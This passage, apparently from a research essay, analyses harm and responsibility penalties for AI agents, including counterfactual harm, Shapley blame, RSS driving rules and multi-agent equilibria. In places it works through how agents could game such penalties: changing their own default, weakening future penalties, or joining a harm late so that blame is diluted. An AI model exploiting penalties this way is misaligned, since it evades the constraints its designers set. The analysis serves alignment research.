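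The penalty does work as a constraint if each person's negative score is set to zero before the scores are added. The one person dies if the agent kills but would have lived under the baseline, which gives a score of 1. Each of the five lives if the agent kills but would have died under the baseline, which gives a score of −1 that is then set to 0. The total is 1, so the agent's penalty is λ for killing and zero for refusing.

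| Score | Kill the one | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | −4 | 0 |
| Total cut off at zero | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off victim by victim | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility, added over deaths | 1 | 5 |

This constraint gives way when killing would save enough people. Suppose the agent's reward falls by 1 for each death, whoever causes it. Killing the one is then worth −1 − λ and refusing is worth −5, so the agent refuses only if λ is above 4, the net number of lives saved. If killing m people would save n others, λ has to exceed (n − m)/m. With λ = 10, the agent won't kill one person to save ten, is indifferent at eleven and kills to save twelve. This matches threshold deontology, the view that constraints give way when enough is at stake. A penalty can't produce a stricter constraint unless λ is infinite or the agent's reward gives no weight to the people it could save.

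The last row of the table comes from Chockler and Halpern's definition, and I think it is the most awkward result for anyone hoping to use their measure as a constraint. Their causal test allows any alternative act. If the agent refuses to kill the one, the five deaths depend on its refusal, because killing the one would have prevented them. The refusal is therefore a cause of each of the five deaths, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Killing gives the agent a total responsibility of 1 and refusing gives it 5, so the penalty favours killing.

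The same thing happens when a colleague offers to defeat two other harmful orders if a committee member votes for this one. If her vote is decisive, she scores 1 for accepting the trade and 2 for refusing it. The degree of responsibility gives her a reason not to join an 11–0 majority, but only because voting against the order can't cause that harm or any other.

A fairly simple repair is to let the causal test compare an act only with the baseline. If the baseline is to vote against harmful orders, refusing the trade scores 0 and accepting it scores 1. A vote for the order at 11–0 still scores 1/6, because the test can still change the other members' votes. The repaired measure therefore gives a redundant contributor a positive score without penalizing anyone for refusing to do wrong for the sake of a good result. It works only if the right baseline is chosen.

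### A penalty on counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, worked out the first detailed penalty that cuts harm off in this way. They compare how well a person fares with how well the same person would have fared, in the same circumstances, had the agent taken a default action. Only a shortfall counts:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility).

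The agent maximises utility − λ × harm. The expected gain from an act over the default provably equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so an ordinary maximiser of expected utility will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. The agent with the harm penalty requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each additional unit of harm, the same exchange rate as in the killing example.

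Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Both treatments save 80%, but treatment 2 kills the 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients who are allergic and would have recovered untreated, while treatment 1 kills no one who would have recovered untreated. With λ = 10, treatment 1 is worth 0.8, no treatment is worth 0.5 and treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

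The cut-off has to be applied to each patient before averaging. If we average over patients first, treatment 2 beats no treatment by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the shortfall is zero and the treatment looks harmless. This is the same mistake as cutting off the total in the killing example.

A second example shows how this differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never takes the certain $10, at any weight, because it treats market fluctuations as its own doing. At a high enough weight it cancels the investment. An assistant with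 the harm penalty multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and otherwise takes the certain $10. Richens and colleagues also apply the penalty to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. With λ = 100 the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day, and they find that a dose with 90% less harm than the usual optimum loses only 2% of the effect.

They also prove that a designer can't get the same result by assigning fixed scores to acts and outcomes. For any such scores, some change in how acts lead to outcomes will make the agent choose a needlessly harmful act, even if it retrains after the change. To avoid such acts, the agent has to know what would have happened otherwise.

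That knowledge is hard to get. Someone who knows only the survival rates, 50% without treatment and 80% with it, can work out that each treatment harms between 0% and 20% of patients, but can't tell the two treatments apart. If the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest basing the penalty on the upper limit, so that the agent is at least as cautious as the designer intended. With λ = 10, such an agent would treat nobody, since each treatment would be worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

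An outside observer checking the agent faces the same difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that, even if an AI system predicts the effects of its decisions perfectly, an observer can in general only bound the harm the system believes it causes relative to a baseline.

### What the baseline decides

The baseline doesn't affect what the agent does under the plain score. Once the score is cut off separately for each victim, the baseline probably matters more than λ. If the baseline is doing nothing, the agent is penalized for making people worse off than they would have been had it done nothing. If the baseline is the most protective act available, the agent is penalized for every failure to prevent harm. In the killing example, the most protective act is to kill the one person. Against that baseline, killing scores 0 and refusing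 scores 5, so the formula that forbade the killing now requires it.

"Do nothing" isn't always the right baseline for a constraint either. Suppose the committee changes its procedure so that an order passes unless somebody objects. All eleven members stay silent and the villagers lose their water. If the baseline is silence, nobody has done any harm, but if it is objecting, each member's silence was decisive. Richens and colleagues leave it to whoever asks the question to supply the default. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because the natural default is that she keeps them. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over. Similarly, a doctor who ignores a patient falls short of the standard treatment, whereas a passing stranger who does the same only fails to help. An agent with some influence over its own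 default could also lower its score by changing it.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that the penalty uses but-for causation, so it overlooks the patients whom treatment 2 kills but who would have died of the disease anyway. They also object that it compares each treatment only with the default and never with the other treatment. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody counts as harming nobody, and they think it inappropriate that leaving patients untreated should be preferable to treatment 2. With the penalty of Richens and colleagues, that happens only when λ is above 3, because treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment is worth 0.5. But Richens and colleagues treat a λ of 100 as reasonable in medicine, so the objection applies to their own use of the penalty.

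Beckers and colleagues replace the default act with a default utility, d, which is a level of welfare that the person can reasonably expect. An act harms somebody if it causes an outcome worse than d and some alternative would have led to a better one. The amount of harm is

max(0, min(d, utility under the alternative) − actual utility),

taken for whichever alternative makes it largest. For example, if a 20% tip is customary, a diner who leaves $20 on a $100 bill does the waiter no harm, even if she has another $10 in her wallet. If she has only $5 and leaves $1, she harms him by the value of $4. The default limits what the waiter can claim, and her means limit what she can owe.

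For patients who can expect a cure, treatment 2 now harms 20%, everyone it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, the patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2. By the same method, giving no treatment would harm 46%, so a doctor can no longer avoid doing harm by withholding treatment. This seems a better account of what a doctor owes a patient, but it is worse as an agent-relative constraint because it penalizes people for failing to help.

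The forced organ donation example from Beckers and colleagues shows the difficulty. Five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. Beckers and colleagues take as the default that everybody continues in their current state of health, and conclude that harvesting the organs harms Billy while leaving him alone harms nobody. By their formula, this is true only if the patients' default is as low as death. If the default is to stay alive, as they are now, then leaving Billy alone causes five deaths that an alternative act would have prevented. The harm is then 5 against 1, which implies that the hospital should kill Billy.

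Richens and colleagues make a related criticism. In one of their examples, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs Bob, whom she would have left alone if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default has to be above his welfare after being robbed, but then Alice has also harmed him by keeping her clubs. In another example, a kind colleague gives the victim of a theft the money he lost, so he ends up at his default and the theft counts as harmless. The default utility is set for the victim and is the same whoever is acting, but a rule about one's own conduct needs a default for each agent.

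In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue that summing each person's harm, weighted by its probability, is not always appropriate. Their later paper suggests adding a penalty, α, whenever a policy harms some identifiable group, which can be a single person, much more than the average. That can protect Billy even if the patients' deaths count as harm. The total is 1 + α for killing him and 5 for sparing him, so the hospital spares him if α is above 4 and the five deaths don't also trigger the penalty. The threshold is again the net number of lives saved. But the penalty depends on how concentrated the harm is, not on who inflicts it, so it would also apply to a hospital that failed to rescue one identifiable person.

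Neither approach penalizes a redundant voter. When the vote is 11–0, the villagers lose their water whatever one member does, so her counterfactual harm is 0. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's modified definition, under which her vote alone isn't a cause, so it does no harm either. Their approach does penalize the chair who signs the order before the committee can vote.

### Holding other people's acts fixed

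The plain score fails because the baseline harm, H(b), doesn't depend on the agent's act. It does depend on that act if we compute it with other people's acts held at what they actually were. When the agent kills the one person, the others kill nobody. With their acts held fixed, nobody would have died had the agent refused, so killing scores 1 − 0 = 1. When the agent refuses, the others kill five. The baseline is that same refusal, so refusing scores 5 − 5 = 0. This gives the agent-relative answer without a cut-off.

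Richens and colleagues use this device, which they call direct harm, for cases of pre-emption. For example, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so. His total loss because of Alice is zero, but with Eve's inaction held fixed he loses everything that Alice took. No single rule suits every situation, though. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to save him from being tortured to death. The two cases have identical causal models, yet most people think that the theft harms Bob and the shooting doesn't, so they seem to use direct harm in the first case and total harm in the second. Somebody would have to decide which measure a penalty uses before the agent acts.

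Direct harm has a worse defect when applied to complicity, because an accomplice usually does his harm through somebody else. Suppose an agent sells a knife to a man who then stabs his neighbour. If the stabbing is held fixed, the neighbour is wounded with or without the sale, so the seller scores 0. The same method that gives the right answer about killing one to save five therefore gives a score of 0 to everyone who only supplies the means.

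In an appendix, Richens and colleagues mention a compromise that uses one penalty weight for direct harm and a lower one for harm that passes through other people's actions. With weights of 10 and 5, an agent would need a gain of more than 10 to stab somebody and more than 5 to sell the knife. This resembles the view that good enough consequences can justify aiding a wrong even when they can't justify committing it. The compromise is probably the closest their paper comes to a penalty for complicity, but they don't develop it, and it still gives a score of 0 to a seller whose customer could have bought the same knife next door.

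### The agent's own acts tomorrow

James Dreier, in "The Structures of Normative Theories" (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), argue that constraints can be described as the pursuit of a goal if each agent has its own ranking of outcomes. On my ranking, my killing one person can be worse than other people's killing five. A penalty on the agent's own score expresses such a ranking in numbers. Christa Johnson, in "The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology" (2019), points out that if what matters is that the killing would be mine, this doesn't explain why I shouldn't kill one person today to prevent myself from killing five tomorrow.

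An agent that maximises its total score over its lifetime would contribute to one harm now to avoid contributing to more later. Suppose the clerk who drafts the committee's orders knows that an armed chief will stand over him tomorrow while he drafts five harmful ones. Refusing then would be far worse for him than any penalty, and nobody else can draft them. If he drafts one harmful order today, for a different village, he will be transferred and the five will never be drafted. With λ = 10, his lifetime penalty is 10 if he drafts the order today and 50 if he doesn't, so he drafts it. The coercion matters because such an agent has a reason to guard against being coerced or altered, but not against contributions it will make freely, since it will make only those it expects to be worth the penalty.

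For sequences of decisions, Richens and colleagues propose that the agent maximise the discounted sum, over every step, of reward minus λ × harm. If each day counts for 0.9 of the day before, the clerk compares a penalty of 10 with one of 45 and still drafts the order.

Their formula can also fail to penalize delayed harm. At each step it compares the reward that follows the agent's action with the reward that would have followed the default action from the same state. Suppose an agent contaminates a well on Monday and the villagers fall ill on Friday. Nobody is worse off on Monday evening, so that step scores 0. On Friday the villagers are ill whatever the agent does that day, so that step also scores 0. The illness may lower the agent's ordinary reward, but the penalty never applies to it. Comparing the long-run results of each action with those of the default would fix this.

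A designer can block the clerk's trade by penalizing only the act the agent is choosing now. Today, drafting the order scores 1 and not drafting it scores 0, and tomorrow's penalties don't affect today's decision. If the clerk's reward falls by 1 for each harmful order, he refuses as long as λ is above 4, the same threshold as in the killing example. Philosophers who give each agent its own ranking of outcomes can do something similar by making the ranking depend on the time of choice as well as on the agent.

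This makes the agent's aims inconsistent over time. Suppose members get 3 for every vote they cast with an overwhelming majority, and λ is high enough that they would refuse the money when they came to vote. An agent deciding today whether to campaign for a seat counts the future payments but not the future penalties, because its joining won't affect any result. It therefore works to win a seat and then declines the payments. Worse, it has a reason today to weaken the penalty it will face later. An agent that correctly predicts its own refusals will avoid the wasted campaign, but it still has that reason.

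I still think penalizing only the present act is the better choice. Under a lifetime sum, an agent could justify behaving badly now by predicting that it will behave badly later, and a designer can't easily check such predictions.

### When the penalty gives a reason to police others

Under the plain score, an agent has as much reason to prevent a stranger's wrongdoing as its own, and it will use force to do so if that gives a better total. The victim-by-victim score gives it no such reason when the baseline is to do nothing, because standing by then incurs no penalty. The agent's ordinary reward may still give it a reason to step in. With a protective baseline, the score again gives the agent a reason to prevent other people's wrongdoing.

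The situation changes once the agent has contributed to the harm. Suppose it sold a knife on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the buyer is about to kill somebody with it. Getting the knife back would lower the agent's utility by 3. If its responsibility score covers its whole history, the sale will count as 1 if the killing goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. With λ = 10, the agent gets the knife back to avoid a penalty of 10. If the penalty covers only the present act and Tuesday's baseline is to do nothing, leaving the knife with the buyer scores 0, so the agent has no reason to act.

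Suppose the agent sold knives to five such men and can stop them only by killing a bystander. An agent scored on its whole history kills the bystander, because being responsible for one death is better than being responsible for five. An agent penalized only for its present act refuses. Penalizing only the present act therefore gives the right answer about the bystander but not about the single knife, which scoring the whole history gets right.

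The choice of baseline can reconcile them. On Tuesday, the default could be for the agent to take back what it supplied if it can do so without hurting anyone, and otherwise to do nothing. Leaving the knife with the buyer then scores 1 and retrieving it scores 0. In the bystander case there is no harmless way to get the knives back, so the default is to do nothing and the killing scores 1. Bob's prepaid golf clubs are similar, because an earlier transaction changes what Alice ought to do by default. But the duty to clean up after oneself then comes from the designer's choice of default, not from the formula.

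Such a duty can also grow large. Suppose an agent has sold tools to a thousand people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the tool to kill somebody, so the expected number of killings is one. With λ = 10, the agent would give up as much as 10 units of reward to prevent that expected killing, and it might lose the least reward by watching all thousand customers. The penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid watching them unless the designer counts being watched as a harm.

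## How do planning and learning agents behave with responsibility in their objective?

In most of the examples so far, one agent chooses while the others' behaviour stays fixed. If several agents carry a penalty, each one's score depends on what the others do, so they adjust to each other. Mu and Najib work out where this adjustment ends for their two driverless cars at a snowy junction. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

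### Two cars in the snow

Car 1 stops with probability 0.8 if it brakes, and car 2 with probability 0.4. The cars crash unless at least one stops. The probability of a crash is therefore 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only car 2 brakes, 0.2 if only car 1 brakes, and 0.12 if both brake.

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide responsibility for the crash between the cars. To measure how much of the crash a group of cars accounts for, they fix what that group did and let the other cars do whatever makes a crash least likely. Suppose neither car brakes. With both choices fixed, the crash probability is 1. With only car 1's choice fixed, it is 0.6, because car 2 would brake. With only car 2's choice fixed, it is 0.2, and with neither fixed, 0.12. So car 1 adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if counted first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if counted second, and it scores the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 or 0.4 and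 scores 0.24. The remaining 0.12 was unavoidable and is assigned to neither car.

Car 1 scores higher because it has better brakes and could have done more to prevent the crash. If car 2's tyres were so worn that it stopped only 20% of the time, its score would fall to 0.12 and car 1's would rise to 0.72. That may be fair to car 2 at the junction, but a penalty based on this score would be smaller for a car with worn tyres, unless the model also has a variable for tyre maintenance.

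The formulas that Mu and Najib print for cars that brake only some of the time conflict with these scores, since they give both cars 0 when neither brakes. Recalculating from their definition, with x₁ and x₂ as the probabilities that the cars brake, gives

- car 1: (1 − x₁)(0.64 − 0.16x₂)
- car 2: (1 − x₂)(0.24 − 0.16x₁).

If car 1 is certain to brake, car 2's score for driving on falls by two thirds, from 0.24 to 0.08. Car 2 is therefore penalized less for behaving badly when car 1 behaves better.

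In Mu and Najib's example, car 1 gets a payoff of 3 for braking and 2 for driving on, car 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for driving on, and a crash gives them −3 and −1 respectively. Suppose each car gets the payoff for its action on every run, plus the crash payoff if they crash. Car 1 then prefers to brake whatever car 2 does, even without a penalty. With car 1 braking, car 2 expects 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 from driving on and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 from braking. The penalty for driving on is 0.08λ, so car 2 brakes only if λ is above 1.92/0.08 = 24. Mu and Najib use a weight of λ = 10, so the cars act as they would with no penalty and crash 20% of the time, compared with 12% if both braked.

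This threshold is a recalculation and doesn't appear in the paper. It also depends on how the payoffs combine. The printed payoff for car 2 fits a different reading, which counts only the runs that end in a crash. On that reading any λ above 5 is enough, but a car would earn nothing for getting across safely, which can hardly be the intended meaning. The published equilibrium, in which car 1 brakes 42% of the time and car 2 brakes 62.5% of the time, rests on the conflicting formulas, and cars that followed it would crash about half the time.

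Car 2's score is the average of two numbers: how much its driving on raises the risk of a crash given what car 1 actually does, and how much it would raise the risk if car 1 did its best to avoid one. When car 1 brakes, the two numbers are equal, so the score is the extra probability of a crash. An agent-neutral penalty of λ times the crash probability would give the same threshold of 24.

Mu and Najib prove that a computer can find such equilibria with a manageable amount of memory if the harm consists of reaching some bad state. They consider only strategies that ignore the past. Their agents don't learn, and Mu and Najib leave combining the score with learned rewards to later work.

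### When behaving better raises the score

A penalty is supposed to make an agent behave better, so a minimum requirement is that an agent's score should not go up when it does. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, checked whether the usual rules meet it. They consider agents that share one goal and fall short of the best result they could have achieved together, and they ask how to divide the blame for the shortfall. They list eight properties that a rule might have. Three are the ones that single out the Shapley value: efficiency (the blame adds up to exactly the shortfall), symmetry (agents that contribute equally get equal blame) and contribution monotonicity (adding more to every group never earns less blame). The other five are:

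- **Validity:** the blame never adds up to more than the shortfall.
- **Rationality:** no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made by changing its own behaviour.
- **Invariance:** an agent that makes no difference to any group gets none.
- **Performance monotonicity:** if an agent switches to behaviour with an equal or better joint result, while the others carry on as before, its blame doesn't rise.
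- **Blackstone consistency:** an agent doesn't get more blame just because whoever assigns it is unsure how the agents behave. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

The Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity, so it can assign an agent more blame for a better action. In an invented example, a car meets an oncoming driver who is on the wrong side of the road. If the car keeps straight on, it crashes with probability 0.5, though it would have been safe had the other driver kept to his side. If it swerves onto the verge, it crashes with probability 0.3 whatever the other driver does. Swerving is better, but the Shapley value gives the car 0.15 for swerving and only 0.1 for keeping straight on. This is because half of the car's score depends on what would have happened had the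 other driver behaved well, and in that case swerving raises the probability of a crash from 0 to 0.3.

Mu and Najib's score gives the same two numbers. They fix a group's behaviour and let everyone else improve, while Triantafyllou and colleagues do the reverse, but the Shapley value is the same. If the car loses c in a crash, swerving reduces its expected loss by 0.2c and adds 0.05λ to its penalty, so it swerves only if c is more than a quarter of λ. With λ = 10, a car that loses 2 in a crash keeps straight on. Raising λ makes this worse because the car then needs a larger crash loss before it swerves.

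Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same fault in a simulation. One agent steers a figure across a grid with dangerous squares, and a second agent can override it at a small loss of reward. The second agent decides when to intervene using a belief about how often the first one steers well, and it does best if that belief is correct. But the correct belief did not minimise its blame under the Shapley value. Penalising such an overseer by its Shapley share would therefore train it to misjudge the agent it oversees.

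They also prove that no rule can combine efficiency (the shares add up to the whole harm), symmetry (equal agents are treated equally), invariance (agents that made no difference are left out) and performance monotonicity. A designer who wants the first three has to accept that some agents will be blamed more for doing better.

Four of the rules they compare give the following results. The committee's scores are calculated here from their formulas, with the villagers' water as the shared goal.

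| Rule | Blame never rises for doing better | Total never exceeds the harm | Member's score at 6–5 | Member's score at 11–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | No | Yes | 0.167 | 0.091 |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | 0.031 | 0.246 |
| Average participation | Only if the same agents still matter | Yes | 0.164 | 0.045 |

Marginal contribution is the improvement an agent could have made by itself, so it is essentially the but-for test again. The Banzhaf index uses the same quantities as the Shapley value but gives every possible group the same weight. The Banzhaf index gives a committee member about eight times as much blame at 11–0, where her vote makes no difference, as at 6–5, where it decides the result. Average participation is the paper's own proposal. For each possible group, it takes the improvement the group could have made, splits it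 equally among the members who matter to at least one group, and averages over all the groups. It works properly in the example of the oncoming driver, scoring 0.15 for keeping straight on and 0.05 for swerving.

So the only rule in the table that never punishes an improvement is the one that assigns no blame to a redundant voter. A second simulation, in which four agents all choose wrongly, shows the same thing. When the task needs only one agent to choose correctly, marginal contribution assigns more total blame than there is harm, and when the task needs two or more, the rule assigns none. Average participation is a reasonable compromise, but it needs a λ of about 66 to deter a member at 11–0, compared with 33 for the Shapley value.

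Triantafyllou and Radanovic have since moved from dividing the blame for a whole outcome to tracing the effects of single actions. With colleagues, they published a method in 2024 for measuring how much of an action's effect passes through other agents' later choices, and one in 2025 for splitting an action's total effect into the part that passes through other agents and the part that passes through the environment. The part that passes through other agents is the quantity that was missing when an agent sold a knife and somebody else used it. In the published work, these methods are used to explain what happened, and nobody seems to have used them as penalties.

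### Planning for the worst case

Mu and Najib's score needs a probability for everything that could happen. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023), by Timothy Parker, Umberto Grandi and Emiliano Lorini, distinguishes several kinds of responsibility without using probabilities. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its plan guaranteed that outcome whatever the others did. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did. In an 11–0 vote, it would be hard to hold any single member responsible in either sense, because no one vote guaranteed the result and changing one would not have prevented it. Mu, Najib and Nir Oren adapted both ideas to games of chance in *Responsibility-Aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) and looked for equilibria that balance responsibility against reward.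 Mu and Najib now criticise that version because it doesn't use counterfactual reasoning or guarantee a fair division.

However, an agent that plans ahead doesn't know that the vote will be 11–0. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) have the agent consider everything that others might do and judge each plan by the worst responsibility it could incur. The agent has several aims, some of which may take priority over others. Their example is a robot, Anna, that has to water the plants, empty the bins and do three other jobs in a shopping centre where a customer may get in the way.

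They prove that an agent minimises its passive responsibility in this sense if and only if it minimises its regret. Regret is how much better things would have turned out under the agent's best alternative, given what the others did. A regret-minimising plan makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be. Economists have used this rule since the 1950s.

Suppose a committee member wants the villagers to keep their water and, as a lower priority, wants to please her allies. If she votes for the order, the worst case is a 5–5 split among the others, in which her vote deprives the villagers of their water. If she votes against it, the worst case is that her vote changes nothing and annoys her allies. Comparing these worst cases, she votes against the order, even if she thinks the odds against a 5–5 split are a million to one, as long as she doesn't rule it out. A penalty on expected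 responsibility would need an enormous λ to produce the same vote.

The same feature makes the rule demanding, because it applies just as strictly to remote contributors. A bus driver who gives the water priority over his job would have to stop driving members to votes, since he can always imagine a vote decided by one passenger. The result also depends heavily on how an agent ranks its aims. If the member cares equally about the water and her allies, she must vote for the order under the rule. At worst she then loses the water but pleases her allies, which counts as a draw, whereas voting against the order might lose her both.

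Parker and colleagues also consider agents that can offer an excuse. When someone says that the member should have voted against the order, she has an excuse if, for some combination of the other votes, her choice would have turned out better. They prove that the plans that minimise inexcusable responsibility are exactly the non-dominated ones, meaning that no other plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. This removes most of the constraint on the agent. The member can vote for the order and say that, had the vote been 11–0, her choice would have pleased her allies and made no difference to the villagers. Her excuse fails only if she cares about nothing except the water, because voting against the order is then never worse and sometimes better.

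Neither version is agent-relative. Like the degree of responsibility, passive responsibility counts five deaths against an agent that doesn't kill one person to prevent them, so the plan with the least regret is to kill the one person.

### Training cars on responsibility

Learning agents don't have a complete model of the game, so they have to estimate their responsibility from experience. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) does this for driverless cars that join a motorway from a slip road among human drivers. It uses responsibility to decide how much each car has to change, rather than subtracting it from the reward.

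During training, the system considers the five actions a car can take at each moment: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. For each action, it generates eight possible futures for the car and its neighbours, five steps ahead, and averages the danger of the worst two. A car's responsibility is how much the danger of its actual action exceeds the danger under a reference policy, which is the car's current policy adjusted to favour safer actions. As a constraint requires, the system sets any negative difference to zero for each vehicle before adding up the differences, so a car can't make up for endangering one driver by making another safer.

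The training step then works roughly as follows:

1. The system finds an update that improves the cars' reward.
2. If the predicted danger stays within fixed limits, it accepts the update.
3. If not, it looks for a nearby update that respects the limits and also reduces each car's risk by an amount that grows with that car's responsibility, up to a maximum.
4. If it can't meet all these demands, it scales down the ones based on responsibility and finally drops them, but keeps the safety limits.

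So responsibility decides who has to improve most, and the limits decide whether anyone has to.

Teng and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with light, medium and heavy traffic, using four to ten vehicles in total. They trained each learning method three times and tested it on 300 runs per traffic level. The table shows the percentage of runs in which every car on the slip road merged without a collision, followed by the percentage with a crash. Each number in the "best rival" column is the best result from any of seven other methods.

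| Traffic | CARGO | Best rival | Same responsibility for every car | No responsibility or correction step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 88.0 / 2.0 | 83.3 / 2.3 | 59.3 / 7.0 | 86.0 / 7.7 |
| Medium | 50.7 / 2.7 | 48.3 / 5.7 | 49.7 / 5.3 | 44.3 / 6.7 |
| Heavy | 31.0 / 4.7 | 18.7 / 10.7 | 13.0 / 6.7 | 11.0 / 14.3 |

The fourth column is the most informative for designing a penalty, because it shows what happened when every car had to improve by the same amount, regardless of what it had done. The cars became timid, and in heavy traffic their average speed fell from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second. In light traffic they merged successfully much less often than cars with no correction. Assigning responsibility seems to help mainly by not correcting the cars that aren't responsible. The evidence that it prevents crashes is weaker, since the difference between crash rates of 4.7% and 6.7% in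 heavy traffic is within the variation between runs. Even with the full method, almost two thirds of the runs in heavy traffic ended with no crash and no completed merge.

In light traffic, Teng and colleagues also replaced their correction step with a standard method that adds the safety cost to the objective with an adjustable weight, like λ. Success fell to 30.3% and crashes rose to 22.7%. The safety cost measures danger, not responsibility, so this doesn't directly test Mu and Najib's kind of penalty, but it is a reason for caution about weighted sums in general.

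A weakness of the reference policy's formula is that the system requires the least change from the cars with the worst habits, at least until the general safety limits force one. Suppose speeding up has a danger of 1 and slowing down a danger of 0. A car that does each half the time scores about 0.73 when it speeds up. A car that speeds up 99% of the time scores about 0.03 for the same act, because its reference policy is nearly as reckless as the car itself.

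The method also has to learn which cars influence which others. In a test with three vehicles that shared a hidden preference for certain manoeuvres, it almost always found the two real influences. But when those influences were weakest, it also reported two that didn't exist, one in 68% of cases and the other in 57%. Such a mistake could lead it to hold a car partly responsible for danger to a vehicle the car didn't affect. Because the score compares a car's action with a safer one while predicting how the others will respond, it is zero for both cars when each one's action alone makes a crash certain.

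### Blame as a driving rule

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, took a different approach in 2017. It proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines when a car is to blame for an accident and forbids any action that could leave the car to blame for one. The planning software can then optimize freely for speed and comfort among the remaining actions. RSS has no λ and no degrees of blame.

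The model turns five rules of sensible driving into mathematics:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where you can't see well.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance to the car in front. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a while it responds and then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The safe distance is

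d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. For example, at 20 metres per second for both cars, with ρ = 1, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8, the distance is 56.5 metres. If snow halves both braking figures, it is 92 metres. Once the gap is too small, the rear car has to respond by braking, and if it doesn't and they collide, it is to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if every car responded properly and the assumptions held.

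This comes closer to an agent-relative constraint than any of the scores above, because whether a car is to blame depends on how it responded. If two cars both respond badly, one car's bad response doesn't reduce the other's blame. The fifth rule adds a duty to rescue others, but that duty doesn't extend to causing one accident to prevent a worse one. The rules would also assign blame at an earlier point in the snowy junction example than Mu and Najib do, because a car that must give way and has only a 40% chance of stopping was already driving too fast before it had to choose whether to brake.

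The drawback is that a lot depends on the assumed numbers. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast argued in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that allowing for the worst case in braking, slopes and road surface can make a car much too cautious and still not guarantee safety in some situations. Conditions can change halfway through a stop, for instance if the front car brakes on dry road and the rear car reaches ice. A cautious car also leaves a gap that other drivers will move into, and then has to fall back again. The proof covers only what the car knows, so a car that fails to see a pedestrian can follow every rule and still hit her.

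Mobileye built RSS into its own driving software, and Nvidia published a rival model, Safety Force Field, in 2019. In 2022 the engineering body IEEE issued a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions that such models of blame have to make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. It doesn't require anyone to use Mobileye's formula, and it leaves developers and regulators to choose the values.

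## Could an agent lower its penalty by involving others?

Unlike Mobileye's driving rules, most of the scores depend on how many agents take part, and some also depend on who carries out the harmful act. An agent that maximises its reward minus λ times its score can therefore gain by changing either of these, even if the harm stays the same.

### Joining late

Suppose a harm needs six contributors, taking part is worth 1 to an agent, and λ is 10. The agent takes part if its score is below 1/10. If m contributors take part in total, the thresholds are as follows.

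- Under the but-for test, each of six contributors is decisive, scores 1 and pays 10. With seven, any one of them could drop out and leave the six that the harm needs, so all of them score 0. The agent joins as the seventh.
- Under the Shapley value, each contributor scores 1/m and pays 10/m. With ten contributors the penalty is exactly 1, which cancels the gain. With eleven it is 0.91, so the agent joins as the eleventh.
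- Under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, m − 6 of the others have to drop out before the harm depends on the agent, so it scores 1/(m − 5). With fifteen contributors the penalty is exactly 1. With sixteen it is 10/11, or 0.91, so the agent joins as the sixteenth.

Raising λ to 100 means the agent first joins as the 101st contributor under the Shapley score and as the 106th under the Chockler–Halpern score. Under the but-for test, it joins as the seventh at any λ. A designer who knows that at most 50 agents could take part can therefore deter all of them by setting λ above 50 under either graded score. This is harder if the agents are software that somebody can copy.

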